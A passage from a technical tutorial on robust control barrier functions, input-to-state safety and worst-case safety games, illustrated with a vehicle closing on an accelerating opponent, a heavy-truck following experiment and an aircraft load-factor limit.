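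Freire and colleagues also prove a robust version of the converse for ordinary CBFs. Its one added requirement is that the commands that keep the closed and bounded set invariant against every admissible disturbance vary continuously with the state.

### An opponent that accelerates

Now suppose the opponent can accelerate towards the filtered vehicle at up to d̄ = 25 m/s², half of the vehicle's own braking limit. Keeping the old barrier and subtracting the worst-case term fails, because at the boundary of the old safe set the robust condition requires 75 m/s² of braking and the vehicle can brake at only 50 m/s².

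The old barrier assumes that full braking reduces the closing speed by 50 m/s every second. Against the opponent's full acceleration, the closing speed falls by only 25 m/s every second, so the designer has to rebuild h from the worst-case stopping distance:

h = r − r_min − v²/(2·25) for v > 0

with h = r − r_min when the vehicles are separating. Its derivative for v > 0 is

ḣ = v(u − 25 − d)/25.

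In the worst case, d = 25, this becomes v(u − 50)/25. Full braking makes it zero, so a permitted command exists everywhere in the new safe set and h is a robust CBF.

Suppose that the closing speed is 200 m/s, the vehicle is 1,000 metres beyond the minimum separation, and α(h) = 0.5h. The undisturbed filter allows 400 metres for stopping, which leaves a margin of 600 metres. Its condition is

4u − 200 ≥ −300, or u ≥ −25 m/s².

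It would let the vehicle coast, or even accelerate towards the opponent at 25 m/s². The robust filter allows 800 metres for stopping, which leaves a margin of 200 metres. Its condition is

8u − 200 − 200 ≥ −100, or u ≥ 37.5 m/s².

The second 200 is the worst-case term, ‖L_p h‖d̄ = 8 × 25. If the learned controller commands zero, the undisturbed filter passes the command unchanged, while the robust filter replaces it with braking at 37.5 m/s².

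The table gives the least braking that each design allows at 200 m/s. A negative number means acceleration towards the opponent.

| Distance beyond r_min | Old barrier | Old barrier with worst-case term | New barrier with worst-case term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 25 m/s² | 50 m/s² | outside the safe set |
| 800 m | 0 m/s² | 25 m/s² | 50 m/s² |
| 1,000 m | −25 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 37.5 m/s² |
| 1,200 m | no restriction | −25 m/s² | 25 m/s² |
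| 1,600 m | no restriction | no restriction | 0 m/s² |

The middle design is dangerous because it looks robust. At 800 metres it allows braking at 25 m/s², although only full braking from that distance can guarantee the separation. It doesn't require full braking until 600 metres, which is 200 metres too late, and at shorter distances its optimization problem has no solution.

The robust filter's hard early braking is necessary if the opponent attacks, but not if it coasts. Suppose the opponent accelerates at 25 m/s² from the start and the controller keeps commanding zero. The undisturbed filter first intervenes after about 0.55 seconds. By then the closing speed is 214 m/s, and the vehicle needs 915 metres to stop but has only 885, so even immediate full braking would leave it 30 metres inside the minimum separation.

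Other designers make different assumptions about the second vehicle. The barrier in *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also uses braking distance, but for an obstacle that moves without accelerating. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) assumes that the other missile accelerates away as hard as it can. This assumption is reasonable when both missiles cooperate to avoid a collision. If the two vehicles in the example each braked at 50 m/s², they would need 200 metres to stop closing. They need 400 metres when the opponent coasts and 800 when it accelerates towards the vehicle at 25 m/s².

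Ordinary traffic falls between cooperation and attack, since each agent has its own destination and the agents do not communicate. Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, studied how safety guarantees trade off against liveness, the ability to reach a destination quickly without long detours or gridlock. In their randomised simulations, policies that considered only the agent's own control had worse liveness than policies that included every agent's control. One decentralised policy, which estimated what every agent would do and corrected the estimate from observed behaviour, performed as well as a central controller that relied on communication. Such estimates may be unsafe against an enemy pilot, who has no reason to behave predictably.

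### Other ways to describe the uncertainty

A norm bound treats all directions alike, which may make the filter brake more than necessary. Suppose that drag always reduces the closing speed by between 2 and 4 m/s every second. A norm bound of 4 m/s² makes the filter guard against an equal push towards the opponent, which drag never produces. If the designer specifies the interval instead, the filter can include at least 2 m/s² of deceleration from drag, and the same barrier requires 6 m/s² less braking.

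*Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2021) generalises this with convex hulls. The convex hull of several points is the smallest convex set that contains them, such as a triangle around three points. Because L_p h·d is linear in d, its smallest value over the hull occurs at a corner. The filter therefore evaluates the term at each corner and uses the smallest value in a single linear constraint, which it adds to the program.

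Including the disturbances that lie between the extremes does not make the safety condition stricter, because the worst case is at one of the extremes. For example, if an opponent will turn hard left or hard right but never fly straight, the designer gains nothing by excluding straight flight. Emam and colleagues prove that a union of convex hulls gives the same condition as the convex hull of the whole union.

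Uncertainty about the controls is harder to handle because the worst case may depend on the command. A worn motor or slipping wheel changes g(x), so the error multiplies u. Emam and colleagues give each corner its own linear constraint, which keeps the program quadratic, but the number of corners can grow quickly. For a wheeled robot with three state variables and two inputs, a separate interval for every entry of g(x) produces 2⁶ = 64 corners. However, the barrier condition uses only the product ∇h·g(x), which has one entry per input, so 2² = 4 constraints are enough.

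Buch, Liao and Seiler (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties*, instead let the error grow in proportion to the command. If a brake delivers between 80% and 120% of what the filter requests, its response lies between two straight lines through the origin, a region that engineers call a sector. The actual input is u + w, where ‖w‖ ≤ θ‖u‖ and θ = 0.2. (If the sector is not centred on the command, the method first rescales g(x).) The condition becomes

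L_f h + L_g h·u − θ‖L_g h‖‖u‖ ≥ −α(h).

The subtracted term now contains the length of u, so the constraint is no longer linear. Buch and colleagues rewrite the problem as a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle online. With a single input, the constraint reduces to two linear constraints, one for each sign of u.

A fixed bound could also cover the faulty brake, but it would always have to allow for the error at full braking. Suppose that the opponent coasts and the vehicle can rely on only 40 of its nominal 50 m/s². The sector bound and the fixed bound then give the same barrier, h = r − r_min − v²/80, and therefore the same safe set. At 200 m/s and 900 metres beyond the minimum, with α(h) = 0.5h, the sector filter lets the vehicle coast because there is no braking error when the brake is off. A filter with a fixed error bound of 10 m/s² requires 10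 m/s² of braking.

| Description | Term added to L_f h + L_g h·u | Constraints on u |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | −‖L_p h‖d̄ | one linear |
| Box | −Σ_i \|(L_p h)_i\| d̄_i | one linear |
| Convex hull, additive | smallest value over the corners | one linear |
| Separate intervals for the entries of g(x) | depends on u and the corner | 2^m linear, for m inputs |
| Sector | −θ‖L_g h‖‖u‖ | one second-order cone |

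Sector bounds cover errors that depend on the current command and time, but not delay or actuator lag. Buch and colleagues point to a method that includes those effects and note that it tends to be more conservative.

A disturbance model can also be too optimistic. A model that shrinks to zero at hover may describe aerodynamic drag well, since drag disappears when a drone hovers. But *Robust Safety-Critical Control of Integrator Chains with Mismatched Perturbations* (2025) points out that a gust can still hit a hovering drone, and that a controller based on this model would be vulnerable to it. A constant bound is more conservative while the drone is moving, but it also covers gusts at hover.

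### When an upper bound replaces the exact worst case

The exact worst case may be hard to compute, so designers often subtract a simpler upper bound instead. Alan and colleagues call this term σ and prove that subtracting it preserves invariance if it is at least as large as the worst effect of the uncertainty at the boundary. A larger σ is still safe if the program has a solution, but it makes the filter guard against disturbances that cannot happen.

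If σ exceeds the true worst case by a constant e, the filter enforces ḣ ≥ −α(h) + e, so the margin h must increase whenever α(h) < e. With α(h) = 0.5h and e = 20 m/s, the vehicle cannot settle within 40 metres of the boundary, although it would be safe there.

Alan and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated inverted pendulum, a 2-kilogram mass on a one-metre rod, with a horizontal force of up to 2 newtons that changed direction during the run. With the correct bound, the filter kept the pendulum in its safe set. With twice that bound, it kept the pendulum in a smaller region inside the set, and with half the bound, the pendulum left the set. Their σ was itself an upper bound, because it multiplied the disturbance bound by the length of the whole gradient ∇h, even though the force acts directly only on the pendulum's angular velocity and not on its angle.

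In the closing-vehicle example, the same shortcut makes the filter require more braking than is needed for safety. The gradient of the new barrier with respect to distance and closing speed is (1, −v/25), but the opponent's acceleration enters only the equation for speed. At 200 m/s the exact term is 200 and the shortcut gives 201.6. This small difference raises the braking required at the boundary to 50.2 m/s². The filter's program then has no solution, although braking at 50 m/s² would keep the vehicle safe. At 10 m/s the exact term is 10, the shortcut gives 26.9, and the required braking rises to 92 m/s². The designer would have to move the boundary outward to accommodate the shortcut's error.

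Designers sometimes choose an upper bound for mathematical convenience. The norm ‖L_p h‖ is not differentiable where L_p h is zero, which is a problem for methods that differentiate the constraint again. *Robust Control Barrier Function Design for High Relative Degree Systems* (2024), which deals with unknown moving obstacles, replaces the norm with √(ε + ‖L_p h‖²) for a small positive ε. This function is smooth and always larger than the norm, by at most √ε. A larger ε makes the filter more conservative, so the designer must balance smoothness against unnecessary intervention.

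The full worst-case term is needed only at the boundary of the safe set, because the condition in Nagumo's theorem applies only there. Alan and colleagues list a method that multiplies the term by a factor equal to 1 at h = 0 and at most 1 inside the set. In the example at 1,000 metres, a factor of e^(−h/200) would reduce the required braking from 37.5 to 21.7 m/s². The safe set would still be invariant, but the margin could shrink faster than α alone allows, and the vehicle would have to brake harder later.

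### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes the functions f, g and p are known. Real vehicles differ from their models, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest a model that explicitly includes the uncertainty. The designer can count model error as part of d, but the bound must then cover the error and the opponent's manoeuvre together.

It also assumes that the state is known, including the opponent's position and velocity. Suppose the sensors report a closing speed of 200 m/s when the true speed is 205. The vehicle then needs 840 metres to stop against the opponent's full acceleration, 40 more than the filter calculates. *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper on measurement error, discusses measurement-robust CBFs, which add another term to the condition. They need a known bound on the measurement error, and a measurement-robust CBF may not exist even when an ordinary CBF does.

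The barrier condition applies at every instant, but a digital filter computes a command and holds it until the next cycle. In the example, the vehicle starts with a margin of 200 metres and brakes at 37.5 m/s² while the opponent accelerates at 25 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the margin is 0.2 metres below the level guaranteed by the continuous-time proof. If the filter updated only once a second, the shortfall would be 18 metres. Designers can instead write the condition for the next sample, as *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* does, but this makes the constraint quadratic in the command and the program harder to solve.

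The program must also have a solution at every state that the vehicle can reach in the safe set. The example meets this requirement because 50 m/s² of braking exceeds the opponent's 25. A larger bound would shrink the safe set or eliminate it. *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties* (2020) states a similar assumption, that the robot can accelerate in any direction relative to the other agents.

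Finding a suitable h is often the main difficulty for complicated vehicles. Freire and colleagues call the lack of constructive methods a major drawback of robust CBFs. Reachability analysis, which computes the states that a system can be kept in or driven to, works only when there are few state variables. Sum-of-squares optimisation, another systematic method, generally needs polynomial equations of motion. Freire and colleagues instead start from a controller that already stabilises the vehicle and measure how far its disturbed trajectory stays from the constraints. The resulting program has a solution whenever the assumptions hold. Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-robust backup control barrier functions*, similarly extend the look-ahead filter. They simulate the backup controller without the disturbance and bound how far the real trajectory could stray from the simulated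 one.

Finally, the bound has to be true, and data alone may not establish one. Emam and colleagues fitted a box around more than 99% of the disturbances they measured on a wheeled robot, which left out the most extreme ones. They also describe setting limits at two standard deviations for Gaussian noise, which has no finite bound. Such limits contain about 95.5% of each component's values, so if a filter sampled independent noise ten times a second, each component would exceed its limit about once every two seconds. The invariance proof does not cover those moments, although briefly exceeding the limit deep inside the safe set may do no harm.

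## Input-to-state safety when the bound is unknown or exceeded

A robust CBF gives no safety guarantee once the disturbance exceeds the bound d̄, even slightly, as when an opponent accelerates at 26 m/s² and the filter was designed for 25. Often the designer also has no trustworthy value of d̄. Input-to-state safety (ISSf) covers both situations with a weaker guarantee, which allows the vehicle to leave the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance.

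Let δ be the largest size that the disturbance actually reaches. (d̄ is what the designer assumed, which may be different.) A system is input-to-state safe if, for each δ, the larger set

h(x) ≥ −Γ(δ)

is forward invariant, where Γ is strictly increasing and Γ(0) = 0. Without a disturbance, this is the ordinary guarantee.

In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, Kolathaya and Ames (2018) adapted input-to-state safety from input-to-state stability, a theory of how far disturbances can push a stable system from its equilibrium. They were motivated by earlier experiments in which small sensing errors had carried vehicles over the edges of narrow lanes and delays had made drones collide. Engineers usually handled such problems by adding a buffer to the safety margin, but they had no way to calculate how big it should be.

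One of their examples shows that a controller designed without accounting for disturbances can fail badly. The system is ẋ = −x + x²u and the safe set is x ≤ 2. With u = 0, the state decays towards zero and stays safe. But if the state starts at x = 2 and a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the input, it grows without limit. Adding −x² to the input guarantees that a state starting in the safe set never exceeds 2 + δ²/4, where δ bounds the disturbance's magnitude. For this disturbance, the limit is 2.25.

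### Where the limit comes from

The term −x² is L_g h for that system, and the general method works the same way. Suppose the disturbance enters through the control channel, so that the vehicle receives u + d when the filter commands u. The opponent's acceleration in the closing-vehicle example fits this description, because it cancels part of the braking. The filter then enforces

L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −α(h) + ‖L_g h‖²/ε

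where ε is a positive constant that the designer chooses. A smaller ε gives a larger correction. The condition contains no disturbance bound, and it is still linear in u, so the filter still solves a quadratic program.

To find the worst violation, write s for ‖L_g h‖. A disturbance of size δ can lower ḣ by at most sδ, so

ḣ ≥ −α(h) + s²/ε − sδ.

Completing the square gives

s²/ε − sδ = (s/√ε − δ√ε/2)² − εδ²/4 ≥ −εδ²/4

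and therefore ḣ ≥ −α(h) − εδ²/4. With α(h) = ah, the right side is zero at h = −εδ²/(4a) and positive below it. A vehicle that starts in the safe set therefore satisfies

h(t) ≥ −εδ²/(4a).

Doubling the disturbance quadruples the possible violation. With ε = a = 1, for example, the floor drops from −0.25 to −1 when the disturbance grows from size 1 to size 2.

The floor is often pessimistic. A robust CBF would subtract sδ from the left side of the barrier condition. The ISSf term s²/ε is at least that large wherever s ≥ εδ, so it offsets the whole disturbance at those states. The worst case is s = εδ/2, where the input has some effect on h but the squared term is still small. Where s = 0, the ISSf term vanishes, but the disturbance also has no effect on h. As a result, if the inputs are unlimited, a function that strictly meets the CBF condition also meets the ISSf condition, and the designer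 can keep the same h.

### Letting the correction fade

A constant ε adds the correction everywhere, including deep inside the safe set. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, let ε depend on h instead. Their theorem requires that ε never decreases as h increases, and their usual choice is

ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh)

with constants ε₀ > 0 and λ ≥ 0. Setting λ = 0 recovers the constant version. With λ > 0, the correction shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. It also grows exponentially once h is negative, which improves the guarantee. The floor h* is now the solution of

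ah* = −ε(h*)δ²/4.

With ε₀ = a = λ = 1, the floor rises from −0.25 to about −0.20 for δ = 1 and from −1 to about −0.57 for δ = 2. The correction at a margin of 3 is 5% of what a constant ε would add.

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* shows the benefit of a tunable filter by comparing it with a constant one on a simulated pendulum. The constant filter had ε = 0.15, the tunable filter had ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 12, and both guaranteed h ≥ −0.1 against a disturbing torque of 0.75 newton-metres. Both kept the pendulum inside the original safe set, but the tunable filter let it come closer to the boundary, while the constant one pushed it more directly towards its equilibrium.

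### A truck that brakes late

Alan's group developed tunable ISSf for a heavy truck that follows another vehicle. The truck's barrier h is the distance to the vehicle ahead minus a minimum safe distance that depends on both vehicles' speeds. That minimum is 21.5 metres when both drive at 16 m/s and 2 metres when both are stopped.

Alan and colleagues first tested the design in TruckSim, a detailed vehicle simulator, with a lead vehicle that braked from 15 m/s to a stop at up to 8 m/s². An ordinary barrier controller avoided a crash but let the truck get closer than the minimum distance. With a constant ε of 2.5, the truck still got too close. A constant ε of 1.5 prevented this but left a large gap even at constant speed, which they point out would probably invite other drivers to cut in. The tunable version kept the minimum distance without the large gap.

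The group then used a real truck, an International ProStar+ tractor without a trailer. A human steered, and the controller handled acceleration and braking. To make the runs comparable, the researchers recorded one hard-braking manoeuvre and fed it to the truck as the leader's motion. A physical lead vehicle imitated the recording, but they calculated h from the recording.

The experiments compared a nominal cruise controller on its own, with an ordinary CBF filter, and with an ISSf filter. In simulation with perfect actuators, the ordinary filter had kept h above zero. On the road, both the ordinary filter and the nominal controller failed consistently, and one run with the nominal controller ended in a collision.

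The truck was responding late to its commands. The researchers measured the disturbance as the difference between the acceleration the filter commanded and the acceleration the truck delivered. It peaked at about 4 m/s², and they used δ = 4.5 m/s² to leave some margin. When they added the recorded disturbance to the simulation, the simulated truck failed in the same way as the real one.

They then tried nine ISSf settings, running each three times. The table shows six of the settings. The last column shows how much further back than the intended 25 metres the truck settled while both vehicles drove at 16 m/s.

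| ε₀ (s³/m) | λ (1/m) | Guaranteed floor on h | Smallest h recorded | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 m | 22.09 m | 25.43 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 m | 1.02 m | 4.69 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.13 m | −0.45 m | 3.54 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.01 m | 0.78 m | 4.34 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 m | 0.35 m | 4.70 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 m | −1.27 m | 2.22 m |

Five of the nine settings kept h above zero in every run, and the worst violation among the other four was 1.27 metres. The strong constant correction in the first row adds about 2 m/s² of braking at 16 m/s, regardless of distance. The barrier condition only relaxes enough to cancel this once the truck has about 31 metres of spare margin, which would put it about 53 metres behind the leader. In the experiment it settled at about 50 metres.

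The guarantees are much weaker than the results. A floor of −202.50 metres is useless for a truck that follows at 30 metres. The tunable settings raise the floor to a few metres below zero, which is much better but still doesn't rule out a crash. The minimum distance at a standstill is 2 metres, so the vehicles touch at h = −2, and the best of the nine floors is −3.80. The truck avoided the leader in these runs because the real disturbance peaked only briefly, whereas the formula allows for one that stays at its peak.

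The floors also poorly predict which setting works best. The setting with the best floor had the largest violation, and the settings with floors of −7.01 and −202.50 metres behaved almost identically on the road.

The researchers measured δ while the ordinary filter was controlling the truck. A slow actuator lags further behind when its command changes faster, so a filter that brakes harder may face a larger disturbance than the one they measured. The truck also received the leader's acceleration by radio, so the leader's braking was not part of the disturbance. An opposing pilot would not transmit this information, so δ would have to include the opponent's manoeuvres.

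### A g-limit and a collision

Whether a limited violation is acceptable depends on what happens beyond the boundary. For example, an aircraft may have a limit of 9 g on its load factor, the ratio of lift to weight. In a simple model, the filter commands the load factor's rate of change, and gusts add at most δ g per second to that rate. The margin is h = 9 minus the load factor, so ‖L_g h‖ = 1.

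With ε = a = 1, the guarantee allows load factors up to 9.25 g for δ = 1 and 10 g for δ = 2. An airframe with enough structural reserve could survive 10 g briefly, and engineers could inspect it afterwards. But ISSf limits only how far the load factor exceeds 9 g, not for how long. If the disturbance of 2 g per second persisted and the pilot kept pulling, the aircraft would stay at 10 g.

The protection also reduces manoeuvrability somewhat in calm air, where the filter with a constant ε stops the pilot at 8 g. The tunable version with λ = 1 improves on the constant ε both in calm air, where it allows about 8.4 g, and when δ = 2, where it guarantees at most about 9.6 g.

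For a collision, there is no small overshoot to tolerate. The designer has to shrink the safe set first so that the enlarged set still fits inside the original one, as Alan and colleagues suggest. In practice this means replacing h with h − m for some buffer m. The true margin then satisfies

h(t) ≥ m − εδ²/(4a)

as long as the vehicle starts inside the smaller set. With ε = a = 1, a buffer of 0.25 is enough for δ = 1. For δ = 2 it allows a violation of 0.75.

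Choosing m therefore requires an estimate of δ, so the designer again needs a bound. But if the disturbance slightly exceeds the value used to set the buffer, the guarantee allows a slight violation instead of lapsing. This is a greater advantage when the boundary is a separation rule with some distance left before contact than when it is the ground.

### When the vehicle runs out of braking

The ISSf floor assumes that the vehicle can deliver the correction. This assumption is easy to overlook because the added term contains no disturbance bound and so seems to work for any disturbance. Kolathaya and Ames state their condition for a given set of available inputs, so the designer must check it against that set. The truck design's theorems assume unlimited inputs.

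The closing vehicle's original stopping-distance barrier, h = r − r_min − v²/100, fails the ISSf condition even though it is a valid CBF against an opponent who coasts. At the boundary, this barrier already requires full braking. At a closing speed of 200 m/s, the ISSf term adds another 4/ε m/s², which the vehicle cannot supply for any choice of ε.

The designer can keep 25 m/s² of braking in reserve by using the robust filter's barrier, h = r − r_min − v²/50. At 200 m/s the correction at the boundary is then 8/ε, which the reserve can supply if ε is at least 0.32. With ε = 0.32 and α(h) = 0.5h, the formula limits the violation to 100 metres against an opponent who accelerates at 25 m/s², whereas the robust filter allows no violation.

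Suppose the opponent accelerates at 30 m/s². The formula gives a limit of 144 metres. But if the vehicle starts on the boundary, closing at 200 m/s and 800 metres beyond the minimum separation, full braking reduces the closing speed by only 20 m/s every second. The vehicle needs 1,000 metres to stop closing, so it ends up 200 metres inside the minimum. It exceeds the 144-metre limit because the filter commands more than the available 50 m/s² of braking for almost the whole manoeuvre.

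The truck has a similar problem in theory. With ε₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.4 and both vehicles driving at 16 m/s, the correction at the guaranteed floor of −4.38 metres would be about 18 m/s² of braking. Alan and colleagues' 2021 design limited the truck's braking to 6 m/s². Counted as part of the disturbance, the missing 12 m/s² would far exceed the 4.5 m/s² used to calculate the floor.

In *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control*, Almubarak, Sadegh and Theodorou (2023) object more generally that prescribing how fast a barrier may change can make the condition impossible to meet. They instead treat a barrier that becomes infinite at the boundary as an extra state of the system, and design a controller that keeps it finite. They also extend this approach to ISSf for bounded input disturbances.

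### A correction that grows without limit

ISSf accepts a violation when the disturbance is large. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, try to prevent any violation without knowing the disturbance's size. Their reciprocal-resistance barrier adds a term that becomes infinite at the boundary:

L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −α(h) + β(1/h)

where β, like α, is a strictly increasing function that is zero at zero. Let D be the fastest rate at which the disturbance can reduce h. With α(h) = ah and β(1/h) = b/h,

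ḣ ≥ −ah + b/h − D.

For any D, b/h exceeds D + ah once h is small enough, and the margin h must then increase. The filter can be implemented without knowing D. With a = b = 1, the margin cannot settle below 1 when D = 0, 0.41 when D = 2, or about 0.1 when D = 10.

This creates a buffer zone near the boundary, which the vehicle has to leave even without a disturbance. In one simulation, Wang and colleagues used the second-order system from the 2021 tunable ISSf paper, with a = 1, b = 2 and a disturbance of 3 sin t. Trajectories stayed in the safe set under the new barrier but left it under two conventional kinds. However, the nominal controller was meant to bring the system to rest at a point where h = 1. The new condition does not let the system rest anywhere with h below √2, so the filter keeps it away from its target even when there is no disturbance. A smaller b would reduce the buffer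 zone, but the filter would respond later and more sharply.

In a second simulation, a car had to stay at least 80 metres behind a slower one. The new barrier and a conventional robust CBF both kept this distance, and both were slightly conservative. The car's wheel force was limited to 0.3 times its weight, which was enough to handle the mild disturbance.

The theory assumes unlimited inputs, which is a more demanding assumption here than for ISSf. In the example with D = 10, the term b/h has to reach about 10.1 before the margin stops shrinking. Where the input has no effect on h, the ISSf correction vanishes but b/h does not, so some valid CBFs fail the new condition even with unlimited inputs.

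The proof also assumes that the disturbance is bounded, that the state stays in a bounded region, and that the vehicle starts strictly inside the safe set. The condition contains 1/h, so it is undefined at h = 0. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing 1/h with 1/(h + σ) for a small positive σ, but σ must then be less than b/D, so the designer still needs to know the disturbance bound. For example, with b = 1 and σ = 0.4, the term is 2.5 at the boundary, so the disturbance can push the vehicle out of the safe set if D is 3.

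### When the filter sees the wrong state

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* treats an error in the estimated state as an error in the command. If the filter has the wrong state, it issues a slightly different command than it would with the correct state, and the difference acts on the vehicle like an input disturbance.

In the earlier example, the robust filter required 37.5 m/s² of braking at 1,000 metres. If the true closing speed is 205 m/s instead of the measured 200, the filter should have required about 40.3 m/s², so the sensor error has the same effect as losing 2.8 m/s² of braking.

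To guard against such errors, the filter adds two terms to the right side of the barrier condition:

c₁‖L_g h‖ + c₂‖L_g h‖²

The first has the form of the robust CBF's worst-case term, and the second is the ISSf term with c₂ = 1/ε. If an input error is no larger than c₁, the original safe set stays invariant. If it is larger, the margin satisfies

h ≥ −(δ − c₁)²/(4ac₂)

for α(h) = ah. With all the constants equal to 1, an error of size 1 causes no violation and an error of size 2 can push h down to −0.25. The ISSf term alone gave −0.25 and −1. The stronger guarantee requires a larger correction, and in the g-limit example it would stop the pilot at 7 g in calm air instead of 8.

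Larger values of c₁ and c₂ always strengthen the guarantee under input errors if the vehicle can deliver the commands, but they may weaken it under measurement errors. They make the command more sensitive to the estimated state, so the same sensor error produces a larger error in the command. The researchers recommend starting with small values and increasing them until the filter becomes too sensitive.

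They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot in a corridor, with a reference path that ran partly outside the walls. The error in the state estimate was adversarial, always making the robot appear further inside the safe set than it was. An ordinary CBF filter and an ISSf filter both let the robot break the limit at an error of 0.1. The filters with both terms kept the robot inside for errors up to a larger threshold. But with c₁ = c₂ = 2 and an error of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and hardly followed its path.

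Unlike the measurement-robust CBFs described earlier, this filter doesn't require the designer to know the size of the error to build it, but the designer must know that size to tell which guarantee applies. For a bounded safe set, errors below a first threshold leave the original set invariant, and errors between the first and second thresholds leave an enlarged set invariant. The proof gives no guarantee for errors above the second threshold. The filter is guaranteed to have a solution only if the inputs are unlimited. The proof also requires exact equations of motion and a command that varies continuously with the state.

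## Safety as a game between controller and disturbance

The robust barrier for the closing vehicle came from a formula for its stopping distance. Most vehicles have no such formula, and a barrier that an engineer guesses may cover only a small part of the safe states. Engineers can instead compute the barrier by treating safety as a zero-sum game, in which the controller chooses u to maximize the safety margin and an opponent chooses d to minimize it.

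The opponent may pick any disturbance within the bound, so a controller that wins the game can also cope with wind within that bound. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) point out in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that engineers had already used such games to guarantee safety in a variety of problems.

### The Isaacs equation

The game is easiest to follow in discrete time. Let f(x, u, d) now give the state one step later, and let g(x) be the current margin, which is negative exactly when the vehicle is in the failure set. (In earlier sections f and g were parts of the equation of motion.) The safety value function V(x) is the smallest margin that the controller can secure from x onward against the worst admissible disturbance. It satisfies the Isaacs equation, named after Rufus Isaacs, who developed the theory of such games in the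 1950s:

V(x) = min{g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d))}.

V(f(x, u, d)) is the safety margin the controller can guarantee from the next state onward. Minimizing over d gives the margin under the worst disturbance for each command, and maximizing over u gives the largest of these worst-case margins. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that margin and the current one, so a collision now counts even if the future is safe.

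The closing vehicle from the earlier example, modelled in one-second steps, can brake at up to 50 m/s², and the opponent can accelerate towards it at up to 25 m/s². The vehicle's best play is full braking and the opponent's is full acceleration, so V is the robust barrier found earlier, r − r_min − v²/50 while the gap is closing. The vehicle starts 60 metres beyond the minimum separation, closing at 50 m/s. The table gives V one second later for two choices on each side.

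| | Opponent coasts | Opponent accelerates at 25 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle brakes at 50 m/s² | 35 m | 10 m |
| Vehicle coasts | −40 m | −115 m |

The opponent's best reply leaves 10 metres if the vehicle brakes and −115 metres if it coasts, so the controller brakes. This gives V = min{60, 10} = 10 metres, which agrees with the formula.

The order of the operators determines what each player knows when it chooses. The controller chooses a command knowing only the current state, and the opponent then chooses d knowing both the state and the command. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an informational advantage for the disturbance. The advantage makes no difference in the table, because braking is the controller's best command against either disturbance and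 acceleration is the opponent's best reply to either command.

In some games, the order of moves decides the outcome. Suppose an aircraft must pass an interceptor on the left or the right, and the interceptor can block one side. If the interceptor moves second, it blocks whichever side the aircraft picked, but if the aircraft moves second, it takes the open side. The Isaacs equation assumes that the disturbance moves second. This order never gives the controller a higher value than the reverse order, so the equation's guarantee also covers a disturbance that must be chosen without knowledge of the controller's move.

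### Why V ≥ 0 marks the largest safe set

If V(x) ≥ 0, then g(x) ≥ 0, so the vehicle has not failed yet. Some command also keeps V ≥ 0 at the next state, whatever the opponent does. The same argument applies at that state and at every later one, so the vehicle never fails. If V(x) < 0, the opponent has a response to any controller that eventually makes the margin negative. The states with V ≥ 0 are therefore exactly those from which some controller stays safe against every admissible disturbance. They form the maximal robust safe set, which contains the safe set of any robust CBF for the same bound.

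In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) stress that one controller has to work against every disturbance, just as a robust CBF needs one command that works against all of them.

The equation has false solutions, which matter when a computer has to learn V. For example, if no state has a margin below −10, then V(x) = −10 for every x also satisfies the equation, and this solution classifies every state as unsafe. To find the right solution, one can start with V = g and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, V is the margin that the controller can guarantee throughout k steps, and it falls towards the true value as k grows.

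### Turning the value into a continuous filter

The simplest use of V is in a switching filter, which passes the desired command if the worst-case next value of V is at least zero and otherwise applies the command that maximises that value. V can also serve as a barrier function. In continuous time, wherever V is smooth, the controller can always find a command that keeps V from falling, whatever the disturbance, so it can also meet the weaker condition V̇ ≥ −γV. For the closing vehicle, this gives the same robust filter as before.

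Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, built the permitted rate of decrease into the game itself. They wanted the smooth commands of a barrier filter without having to find the barrier by hand. In their game, the payoff is the smallest value over time of e^(γs)g(x(s)), where s is the time elapsed. The value of this game, B(x), is the largest number b for which the controller can guarantee

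g(x(s)) ≥ b e^(−γs)

throughout the horizon. The margin may thus decay at the rate γ but no faster. Multiplying by e^(γs) never changes the sign of the margin, so B ≥ 0 marks the same set as V ≥ 0 over the same horizon, and the filter gives up no safe states.

Wherever B is smooth, some command achieves Ḃ ≥ −γB against the worst disturbance. If the control and the disturbance both enter the equation of motion linearly, this is the robust condition with B in place of h, and a quadratic program can enforce it. B has no gradient at its kinks, but the researchers prove that it still solves their equation in a generalised sense, as a viscosity solution.

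### Why grids fail in high dimensions

The standard way to compute V is to lay a grid over the states, set V = g at each point and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. With 100 points per state variable, the grid for the closing vehicle has 10,000 points. A model with five variables requires ten billion points, which take 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. The fixed-wing aircraft model that Molnar and colleagues simulated has seven variables, so its grid would take 400 terabytes. Each round also requires a separate search over commands and disturbances at every point.

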